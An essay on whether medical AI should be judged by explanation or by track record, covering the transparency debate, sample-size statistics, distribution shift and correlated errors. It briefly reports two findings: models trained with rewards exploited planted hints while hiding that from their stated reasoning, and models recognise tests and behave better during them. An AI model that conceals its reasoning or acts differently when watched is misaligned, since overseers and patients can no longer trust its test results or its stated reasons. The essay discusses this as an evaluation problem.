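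London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows the loads and materials well enough to calculate it. Doctors' knowledge of causes is much less complete, so a medical explanation can be convincing and wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which takes out the breast and the chest muscle beneath it, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than those who were not.

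London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causes are poorly understood, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer that shows up on scans. An opaque program finds the cancer in 920 of them, and a simpler program whose reasoning a doctor can follow finds it in 850. A hospital that chooses the simpler program misses 70 more cancers and needs to show that patients gain something in return.

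The lithium example supports using an opaque model for a job in which it has done well in trials, but not letting it answer whatever anyone asks. Every lithium tablet contains the same active ingredient, and a trial tests it on a particular condition. London similarly wants regulators to allow an AI system only for tasks on which it has been validated. That was easy to imagine in 2019, when a typical medical system did one job, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. If regulators limited a general-purpose language model in this way, it would lose much of the breadth that led Blumenthal and Patel to compare it with a clinician.

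Identifying what a system has been good at is also harder than it sounds. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients in most danger. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

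London replies that the network was right about who died under the care patients were then getting, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. This is correct, but it doesn't explain how the hospital would notice the mistake. A test on past records would have shown the network doing well, since its predictions matched the recorded deaths. A trial with new patients, which London also recommends, could have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after some of them had come to harm. Anyone reading a simple model could have seen before the trial that it treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk, and asked why.

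### From an accurate program to a healthier patient

Hatherley and colleagues accept that doctors may use treatments they don't understand. Their main objection is that London infers too quickly that an accurate program will improve patients' health. A program that reads scans doesn't treat anyone, and its benefits depend on what doctors do with its results.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, suppose doctors act on 85% of the opaque program's correct warnings and 95% of the simpler program's. The opaque program then leads to treatment for 782 patients, and the less accurate one for about 808. These percentages are invented, and if doctors acted on 90% of the opaque program's warnings, it would come out ahead again, with 828. So accuracy alone doesn't determine which program is better. But London also wants trials that measure what happens to patients, which would count the effects of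 doctors' reactions, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. (Hatherley and colleagues say that putting accuracy first can be a lethal prejudice too.)

Doctors may have good reasons for wanting to understand a program. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted software to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. A pathologist in the second group can make better use of a warning if she knows what prompted it. For example, if the program reacted to a fold in the tissue sample, she can ignore the warning.

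Hatherley and colleagues also argue that if doctors refuse to use opaque systems, developers have reason to build ones that doctors understand, even if the refusal is mere prejudice. This is sensible advice for developers, but it gives regulators little reason to require such systems permanently, because doctors' attitudes may change. Patients' attitudes may also differ from their doctors'. One study of citizens' juries found that people were less inclined to favour explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

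This dispute rests on an assumption that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a myth, that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and a model they can understand. She argues that simple models often perform about as well as neural networks, especially on structured data whose entries already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. When they do, a hospital has no reason to accept the opaque model. But her argument applies less to the tasks that make language models attractive, such as reading a rambling referral letter and picking out the sentence that matters, which no short formula can do.

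### Asking AI for the reasons people give

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known version of the parity argument. It challenges the demand to see inside AI systems. A British House of Lords committee made such a demand in 2018, when it declared it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes.

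Zerilli and colleagues reply that nobody explains human decisions in this way. In their example, Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving to buy a house. These reasons explain her decision well, and a catalogue of the activity in her neurons would be no use to her friends. The explanation takes Dennett's intentional stance rather than his design stance, which explains how a thing's parts work together. Zerilli and colleagues think that people who want to justify a decision, including judges and officials, give reasons like Mary's, and that AI should provide similar explanations.

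Some examples about car insurance come from a study by Reuben Binns and colleagues. A driver might learn that her age and experience counted in her favour and her night driving counted against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She can check these facts and perhaps drive less at night. Ten pages about the layers of a neural network would not tell her what to dispute or change.

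This is a good account of what the driver needs, but other people need different things. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can suit one audience and be inadequate for another. The driver's letter is little help to an engineer who wants to know whether the insurer's program will fail next winter. Authorities don't always settle for stated reasons from people either. Airline pilots have to pass regular medical examinations because a pilot can give excellent reasons for her decisions and still have a heart condition that could kill her mid-flight.

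People are also easily satisfied by reasons. Zerilli and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. More people agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", though everybody in the queue had to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues use this to show that having to justify oneself to a group doesn't guarantee good justifications. The result is also a problem for their own proposal, because if people accept empty reasons from one another, a regulator can't assume that software is acceptable just because its reasons satisfy the people who receive them.

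Their second main claim is that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would demand much more transparency from whoever decides on parole than from whoever recommends films. They use this principle to answer the objection that a single program can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, so both should face a high standard.

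They respond less convincingly to the objection that people can lose their jobs or go to prison for bad decisions, while software can't. They say that people need such threats only because they face temptations, which machines do not. This was more plausible for the decision programs of 2018 than for language models that developers train with rewards. When training rewarded models for exploiting planted hints, as described earlier, they used the hints more and almost never mentioned doing so in their reasoning. Rewards can therefore produce bad behaviour in software too, whether or not the models feel tempted.

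### Design faults and networks without reasons

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) describe two kinds of situation in which AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

One is a fault in the design, as in the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when the sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. In Mary's style of explanation, the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. Investigators needed to know about the sensor, because a designer who had allowed for a false reading could have made the system safer.

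Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that such explanations matter for people as well. If someone with a certain neurological disorder shouts obscenities, the disorder explains it, and it would be misleading to look for the person's reasons. But scientists know far too little about the brain to explain most human decisions this way, whereas engineers often can for software. People also choose how to design software, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this makes them more responsible for what it does than for what other people do. They see both points as reasons to expect more transparency from software.

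The crash shows why investigators need access to designs, but the software followed rules that engineers had written, and other engineers could trace what went wrong, whereas nobody wrote the rules in a language model. The crash is therefore a strong argument against letting companies keep known designs secret, but a weaker one for requiring them to interpret billions of weights. Anyone using a language model still has many ordinary design facts to disclose, such as which records the model can search and what happens when a search fails. If a hospital's model takes every patient's allergies from one database that is sometimes out of date, the hospital may have the same weakness as a system that relies on a single sensor.

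Günther and Kasirzadeh's other situation involves what they call a proper black box, a system whose workings don't correspond to any reasons that people could recognise. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures. One of the quantities it relies on is

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is a number for the colour of one pixel. The formula is exact, but nobody can turn it into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". An explanation like the one about driving at night would be no better. It might be true that the network would have detected a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture the colour of that pixel might make no difference.

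In such cases, they argue, people must fall back on explanations of the design. It's not clear how much this would achieve. If no one can understand the formula, publishing it makes the network more transparent only in the sense that people can see the arithmetic. It might be better to test the network more thoroughly, or not to use it where errors are serious. Researchers have made some progress since 2021 in finding recognisable features inside networks, so a system that looks like a proper black box now may not remain one.

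Language models can nearly always produce reasons in plain English, so the recipient doesn't notice that anything is missing, whereas someone given a meaningless formula at least knows that she hasn't understood.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that both sides have overlooked part of what people do when they give reasons. Suppose a recruiter tells a candidate that she rejected him because he had too little relevant experience. She may be wrong about why she rejected him. But once she has given this reason, others expect her to stick to it, and if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will complain. She therefore has an incentive to make experience count in later decisions, so a reason that was false when she gave it can become an accurate guide to how she will decide in future.

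Peters finds some support for this in later work on choice blindness, where people defended a choice they had never made. When asked to choose between the same two faces again, participants tended to pick the one they had originally rejected but then explained choosing. Strandberg and colleagues similarly gave people false feedback about the political opinions they had reported. Many accepted the feedback, and their opinions still showed the change a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the opinions falsely attributed to them.

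Peters contrasts this with explanation programs such as LIME, which are separate from the system they explain. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose it reports that a system for predicting reoffending relies on a prisoner's age, when the system actually uses ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. Giving this explanation does not change the system, so it will go on using ethnicity and the explanation will stay false until a person discovers the error.

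Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI for this reason. Even that may overstate how transparent some people are. He infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But colleagues rarely compare a recruiter's decisions over a year. The psychologists Goldberg studied were inconsistent enough that formulas imitating them did better, and it took a researcher to reveal this. Commitments are likely to work best where someone keeps records and checks them, such as in a court that publishes its judgments. Commitments also don't help the first candidate, who still has a false account of why he didn't get the job.

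A language model differs from LIME in that a reason it gives can influence what it writes later in the same conversation, because it continues from all the text so far. If it has just rejected one candidate for lack of experience, it may well treat the next one the same way. In a new conversation, the earlier reason has no influence unless the software has saved it and supplies it again. An employer could arrange for that and test whether it works, doing for the model what the recruiter's colleagues do for her.

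Peters also points out that an expert's intuitions may have begun as explicit reasoning. A doctor who can no longer say why she distrusts a combination of drugs may once have learnt the reason in a lecture. He thinks this makes her opacity less worrying than that of a network that found its own patterns in data, though he concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way. Language models learn from text that includes experts' reasons as well as their conclusions, so the contrast is less clear for them than for a network trained only on scans.

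### Prejudices nobody has met before

Hill's own objection to premise 2 would hold even if people and AI were equally bad at explaining themselves. He thinks human opacity is acceptable because the hidden processes in people are "stable, uniform, and safe". Some writers fear that an AI told to make paper clips might try to turn everything in the universe into paper clips. Hill observes that, whether or not they are right, nobody fears this of a human factory manager, although her brain is just as hard to read.

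Hill makes the same point about discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI may find new ways of being racist and of hiding it. He gives no detailed example, but *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) describes how it might happen. A system with no information about race might combine applicants' postcodes and universities, and so reach much the same decisions as if it had that information. An employer who knew about this could test for it by comparing results for different races. It would be harder to catch a system that marked people down for a turn of phrase common among those who learnt English late, because few employers would think to check for it.

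Zerilli and colleagues are more optimistic about bias in AI. They argue that human prejudice is often tied to emotions such as fear and can persist despite any amount of contrary evidence, whereas developers can correct much of the bias in software by using better data. Even if they are right, this doesn't refute Hill, because someone has to find a prejudice in software before removing it.

"Familiar" would describe human beings more accurately than Hill's "safe", since people have started wars for reasons that their own allies failed to foresee. Societies have had a long time to learn how people go wrong and to build safeguards against it. Airlines limit pilots' hours because tired people make mistakes, and judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest. Neither rule would help with a program, which doesn't get tired and has no financial interests.

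Hill has shown that a regulator needs some additional assurance about AI, but it's less certain that greater transparency is the way to provide it. Researchers can interpret only a small part of what happens inside a large language model, so no company could comply with a law requiring full disclosure of its model's prejudices. More varied tests, or a slower introduction with close monitoring, might provide more assurance than an explanation would.

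His conclusion is also milder than it first appears, because he would judge every decision-maker, human or AI, by how stable, uniform and safe its hidden processes are. If new kinds of human beings came along who developed as quickly and unpredictably as AI does, he says, people shouldn't entrust decisions to them either.

### Comparing AI with experts

Ross thinks AI's transparency should be compared with that of experts rather than ordinary people. Philosophers tend to ask whether AI is as transparent as an ordinary person, who should be able to explain a decision in terms that most others understand. Experts don't meet that standard. A patient can't follow all of her doctor's reasoning without something like a medical education, but she can still sensibly take the doctor's advice.

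Ross draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that people can have good reason to accept an expert's conclusion even if they couldn't do the inquiry themselves and can't judge the evidence. Their reason is that the expert has good reasons, which they can believe because institutions such as medical boards have checked her competence.

Ross derives three conditions from this for using opaque AI where decisions seriously affect people's welfare. Neither people nor transparent models should have already done the task on the scale required, transparent models should be unable to do it in practice, and there should be no way to explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. A forecast of how extreme weather will affect the world's harvests might qualify. Ross acknowledges that many existing uses of opaque AI would not. Her conditions would also make it hard to justify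 using opaque AI for ordinary loan decisions, which a simple scoring formula can handle.

Comparing AI with experts suits Blumenthal and Patel's proposal better than comparing it with ordinary people. But a doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient mainly because the patient lacks training. Another doctor can often follow it, and this is partly how medical boards check competence. A large neural network is opaque even to the people who built it. No board of examiners understands such a network the way senior doctors understand a junior doctor, so a board would have to rely much more on the network's results.

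The difference is smaller where experts depend on intuition. A second radiologist may be no more able than the first to say why a shadow looks wrong. London makes a similar point about doctors who adjust a treatment for a patient unlike those in the trials, since it may be unclear what information they used or whether another doctor would have done the same. An opaque model is therefore best compared with a human expert working by intuition, and people have good reason to trust her only if she has had the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe.

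### The same standard and the same evidence

Separating a standard from the evidence that someone meets it resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose a hospital requires both doctors and language models to reduce the dose of a certain drug for patients with weak kidneys. To check whether a young doctor will follow this rule, an examiner might ask her about two or three patients. If she explains that the kidneys remove the drug from the blood, the examiner can expect her to apply the rule to other patients, including one whose kidney trouble appears only in a blood test.

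A language model could give the same explanation word for word, but the examiner has less reason to expect it to reduce the dose when the only clue is a number in the middle of a long table. She would do better to test it on hundreds of cases, with the information placed and worded differently. The model faces the same standard as the doctor, but the hospital needs more evidence that the model meets it.

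Zerilli and colleagues are largely right about standards. If an applicant deserves to know why a bank refused her a loan, she deserves an explanation whether a person or a program made the decision. Hill is also right that people start with much better evidence about one another. An examiner is human and has lived among people all her life, so she can guess how a tired or overconfident doctor will go wrong. With a model, she has to replace some of that knowledge with tests or with what researchers can discover about how it works.

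It is also easier to collect evidence about a model than about a doctor. Besides rerunning cases, a hospital can give copies of the same model to several independent testers and let them examine its internal activity. No doctor could be tested this way, and she would have a right to refuse if she could. Günther and Kasirzadeh note that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency.

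For this reason, AI could become more open to scrutiny than the officials it assists or replaces. Zerilli and colleagues describe how much of a judge's work escapes review. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was telling the truth, because only the judge saw the witness. If a program had assessed the same evidence, an appeal court could rerun it with one detail changed. The court might still be unable to explain how the program worked, and it would need the exact version used at the trial, which its supplier might have withdrawn since.

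Zerilli and colleagues allow for a higher standard only if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They think regulators could then reasonably demand more of it, to get the best out of it. They saw no similar case for transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that AI could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh have since argued this about the design of many systems. They add that people should make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can. If a bank can rerun a refused application with a different postcode for a few pence, it has little excuse for not doing so, even though a loan officer couldn't run the same check on her own decisions.

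Copying a model to ten thousand clinics also copies its blind spots, so a patient who goes to a second clinic may get the same mistake again. A second doctor might catch the mistake, because doctors have different blind spots. Zerilli and colleagues' comparison with a supreme court doesn't quite cover this, since a court's judgment is public and lawyers can criticise it, while the same wrong answer in many separate consultations may go unnoticed for a long time. Their own rule that higher stakes call for a higher standard would allow a regulator to ask for much more evidence about a widely used model than about any single doctor.

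## What a record of good performance can establish

Regulators can count how often a language model's answers are right even if they can't tell why it gives them. Patients judge most doctors in much the same way, by reputation and results, without understanding the medicine. Philosophers were asking when this is reasonable long before language models existed.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

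In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a layperson who hears two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, how people who know the field rate them (including their formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A language model's arguments are weak evidence that it is right. Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't follow two experts may still notice that one of them has an answer to every objection. But he warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than she is, and a language model is fluent whether or not it is right. Biases are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug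 companies. A developer's tests of its own model call for similar caution.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can have, but he asks how she can check the expert's past answers if she doesn't know the answers herself. He replies that a question can be too hard for her at one time and easy later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who couldn't have repaired her own car can tell whether it starts once the mechanic has finished. Because a repair can go wrong in so many ways, a mechanic who keeps succeeding is unlikely to be guessing.

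Medical advice is harder to check, because a patient sees only her own case, and if she recovers after taking an antibiotic, she might have recovered without it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that nobody can reasonably expect ordinary people to evaluate the reliability of a model that makes decisions about them, because this takes statistical and technical expertise. That job falls to developers and to the authorities that use the model. The patient therefore has to rely on whoever kept the record, and may need Goldman's other kinds of evidence to judge them.

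### Believing a process because it is reliable

Goldman also developed reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In his example, a good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is luck, but one from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), apply this idea to computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. They give four sources of evidence for reliability, and a track record is only one of them. Developers can compare the simulation's output with known solutions and with measurements. They can also check whether differently built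 models agree. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing, though one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. Developers can draw on the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and experts can judge whether the simulation's assumptions are sound.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the theory to medicine, and Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning in general. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, staff are justified in trusting its doses even though nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program could justify this trust by explaining the first, since the second may also be opaque and need explaining itself.

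Their own theory has the same problem, because Durán and Formanek require the evidence of reliability to be reliable as well. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is unreliable if its number generator doesn't produce random ones. They admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. If an endless chain is no reason to give up on track records, it is no reason to give up on explanations either. Durán and Jongsma also concede a good deal to defenders of transparency by calling it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

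Ganapini (2021) complains in a summary of *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that the sources of evidence are still quite unclear. Durán and Jongsma had already told earlier critics in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that they never meant their list of sources to be complete or ranked. An open, unranked list may suit scientists, but a regulator has to know what to do when a model performs very well and experts distrust its assumptions.

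The theory also fits simulations better than language models. A weather simulation uses equations for the movement of air that physicists have tested in many other ways, so its past forecasts are not the only reason to believe the next one. Nobody wrote equations for a language model's medical advice, so trust in that advice has to depend more on the model's record. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes a similar reliabilist approach in physics but treats how to evaluate an opaque method as a separate question, and that question is where most of the difficulty lies for language models.

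Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that reliability depends on which patients a hospital counts. Suppose a hospital compares a model with its doctors on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have weak kidneys. The model is right about 870 of the other 900 patients and 70 of the 100 with weak kidneys, or 940 in total. The doctors are right about 830 and 90, or 920. The model is more reliable overall, but a patient with weak kidneys is better off with the doctors. If she is also over 80 and the hospital tested only six such patients, she can't learn much from its figures.

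Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

### How many cases are enough

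*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, says that people's trust in AI agents should depend partly on "demonstrable competence". How much testing would it take to demonstrate competence?

Suppose a model makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of consultations, and each consultation is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* consultations without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no errors can't conclude that *p* is zero, but she can work out how large *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at a chance of 5%:

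(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 consultations without a serious error, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 consultations without one. If a single error turns up, she needs about 47,000 in all. (The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a clean run of 30,000 would happen no more than one time in twenty.)

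Somebody also has to check the answers. At ten minutes per consultation, a doctor would need 5,000 hours to check 30,000 of them, or nearly three years of full-time work. She will also miss some errors, which makes the model look safer than it is.

No newly qualified doctor has a record of 30,000 consultations. A family doctor who sees 25 patients a day, 220 days a year, would need about five and a half years to reach that number. Examiners can pass a new doctor after far fewer cases because they already know a good deal about how people learn and make mistakes, whereas a regulator knows much less about models.

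The rarer an error is, the more testing is needed to show that a system's error rate is low enough. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how much testing driverless cars would need. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a lower rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

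Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner. By late 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Its own analysis found roughly 80% fewer crashes causing injury than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. A record of that length can show a large difference in injuries, but it is too short to establish whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. A hospital using a generative AI model would face the same problem. It would notice clumsy wording within a week but might take years to discover a fatal drug interaction.

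### When the patients change

The rule of three assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the tested ones. If later cases differ from those tested, which is called distribution shift, even a long record can be misleading. Hatherley describes a hospital that installs new record-keeping software, so the model receives the same facts in a different format. In another example, wealthier people move into the area and bring different patterns of disease.

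He also imagines that a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many more people to see a doctor about a rare condition. Suppose a program detects 90% of patients with the condition and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. Of the first 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition, so the program gives 90 correct warnings and 45 false ones. After the news, another 1,000 people come in, none of whom has the condition. The program flags 50 of them, bringing the totals to 90 correct warnings and 95 false ones. The share of correct warnings has dropped from two-thirds to less than half, although the program is as good as before at telling the sick from the healthy.

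A hospital could correct for that fairly easily once it noticed. Open-ended conversation is harder. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that what users write depends on the model's earlier replies, the design of the interface and how people fit the software into their work. A large collection of past conversations doesn't show what future ones will be like. They conclude that an average test score isn't a guarantee unless someone can justify the link between the test and the intended use, which is easier if the model has a narrow job.

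More data can close some of these gaps if it comes from new settings. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study by John Zech and colleagues, who tested programs that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The programs' accuracy varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could use signs of which hospital an image came from. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, recognising the hospital helps a program guess the diagnosis. Testing the program on more images from the same hospitals would not reveal this shortcut, but testing it on images from a new hospital could.

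### When the system changes

Goldman's espresso drinker can expect a good cup tomorrow only if she still has the same machine. Developers of language models often release a replacement within months. At 100 consultations a day, a hospital would take 300 days to collect its 30,000, and by then the supplier might be about to withdraw the model.

An update may improve a model on average and still make it worse for some patients. Hatherley reports that adding new training data can reduce a model's accuracy overall or for the group on which it already performs worst. Even changing the order of the training data can make a substantial difference. A doctor who enters the same facts about two similar patients, one before an update and one after, might therefore get two different diagnoses, and the later one is not necessarily right.

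Updates also affect the people who use a model. With experience, a doctor learns when to accept its answers and when to check them. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted this knowledge, and teams of people and software became sharply less accurate until the people had adjusted. A hospital that tested only the software could record an improvement while its doctors started making more mistakes.

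A language model's good record may not carry over to its successor. Goldman allows that teachers' records can support trust in a pupil, since someone trained by experts with good records has plausibly acquired similar knowledge and methods. But a pupil also has a human mind like her teachers', and doctors have seen how earlier pupils turned out. A new language model may have a different design and different training data, even if it keeps its predecessor's name.

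Unlike medical boards, testers can run the old test cases on the new model in a few hours. This works well for single questions but less well for whole conversations, because a patient's second message was a reply to what the old model wrote.

### A thousand clinicians and a thousand copies

The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each make a serious error in 1% of cases, independently, and each sees a patient with the same unusual combination of symptoms. About 10 patients will get the wrong advice, and the chance that more than 20 will get it is well under 1%.

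Now suppose that 1,000 clinics use copies of one model, which gives the wrong advice for 1% of such combinations and always answers the same question the same way. There is a 99% chance that all the patients get good advice and a 1% chance that none of them do. On average 10 patients get the wrong advice, as before, but with the model all 1,000 could get it on the same day.

A track record also provides less evidence when the tests share errors. Suppose 30,000 test consultations consist of 300 cases, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and the model gets all the wordings of a case right or all of them wrong. The tester then has only 300 independent results. If she finds no errors, she can be confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100, but not that it is below 1 in 10,000, as she could with 30,000 independent results. She would need to test new cases to establish a lower rate.

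These examples are extreme. Clinicians learn from the same textbooks and so share some errors, while a model that generates its words partly at random may answer the same question differently each time. A hospital might therefore ask the model twice, hoping for the equivalent of a second opinion.

Goldman's discussion of agreement among experts shows when this would help. He describes a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. If the guru and a thousand followers agree, a layperson has no more evidence than if she had heard from the guru alone. Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. For two experts, X and Y, who both say that a patient has cancer, the ratio is

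[P(X says cancer | cancer) × P(Y agrees | X says cancer, cancer)] ÷ [P(X says cancer | no cancer) × P(Y agrees | X says cancer, no cancer)]

Suppose X says "cancer" for 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A "cancer" verdict from X alone has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise the probability of cancer from 50% to 90%. If Y is equally good and independent, and also says "cancer", the combined ratio is 81 and the probability rises to nearly 99%. If Y just copies X, Y will agree whether or not the patient has cancer, so the ratio stays at 9 and the probability at 90%.

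The result is the same if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow whether X is right or wrong. So a model's second answer is not an independent opinion just because it sometimes differs from the first. Asking again is useful only if the model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones, and a hospital would need to measure whether it does.

### What the score measures

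Testers can avoid all these problems and still measure the wrong thing. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three ways evidence can fail to support a claim. The score may not measure what it is meant to measure, the test may not support the conclusion people draw from it, or the conclusion may not hold where people want to apply it. They mention a program that used spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. People with poor access to care cost less because they get less treatment, so a program could predict spending perfectly and still underestimate their needs.

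The same problem affects tests of language models. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 summarized 100 emergency department visits. The study found made-up information in 42% of the summaries and medically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low. A hospital that scored the summaries on readability would have missed these errors, and counting the errors without assessing their harm might have made the summaries seem more dangerous than they were. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

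A model's high score when tested alone may not predict how well people will do with its help. In an experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people considered ten medical scenarios. The models did well on their own, and those scores were a fair measure of their medical knowledge. But people who had help from a model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources. Some people left out important information, some models misunderstood what people wrote, and some people ignored good advice.

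If a trial finds that patients do better when doctors use a model, the improvement is due to the doctors and the model together. The doctors may have asked for missing information or ignored the model's worst suggestions. Mukundan and colleagues therefore argue that such a trial doesn't show that the model would be safe by itself.

Some tests are meant to find out which kinds of failure are possible, not to estimate an error rate. Rachel Draelos and colleagues had doctors look for unsafe answers from four public chatbots to 222 medical questions. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe. Mukundan and colleagues note that these percentages don't measure how often patients get unsafe answers in ordinary use. But the test does show kinds of failure that might not appear in a series of routine questions.

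### Software that recognises a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured the emissions correctly, and testing more cars in the same way would have given the same misleading result.

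Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could come to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. This could happen because its training data describes many tests and its training may reward good behaviour in situations that look like them. Researchers have found that recent models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some write in their chain of thought that a conversation is probably a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved badly more often in some of the tests.

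Good test results may still reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use. Even if a model detects that a question about kidney function comes from an exam, there is no obvious reason for its answer to differ from the one it would give to a real question. The worry is greater for behaviour that training has rewarded or penalised, such as following safety rules or admitting to mistakes. A test is least convincing when it covers such behaviour and looks artificial.

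Testers can make the difference harder to detect by using real records, or by running the model alongside doctors without acting on its answers. Neither is certain to work, since a capable model may pick up clues the testers missed. Anthropic's experiment shows how looking inside a model can help with a problem that counting right answers can't solve.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia network that London discusses rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. It still had an excellent record by the usual measure. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the patient who died as higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model.

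The problem came to light through another program's rules, not through anyone reading the network. Other researchers on the project had trained that program on the same records to produce readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and his colleagues suspected that the network had learnt the same thing, and they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), they returned to the data with a newer kind of readable model and found that a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably because doctors treat people with such a history faster.

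More records would not have exposed the mistake. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die when they go straight to intensive care, and 20% would die if they went home instead. If every hospital sends them to intensive care, the records contain only the 5% death rate. Adding a million more patients would make that figure more precise but provide no evidence of the 20%.

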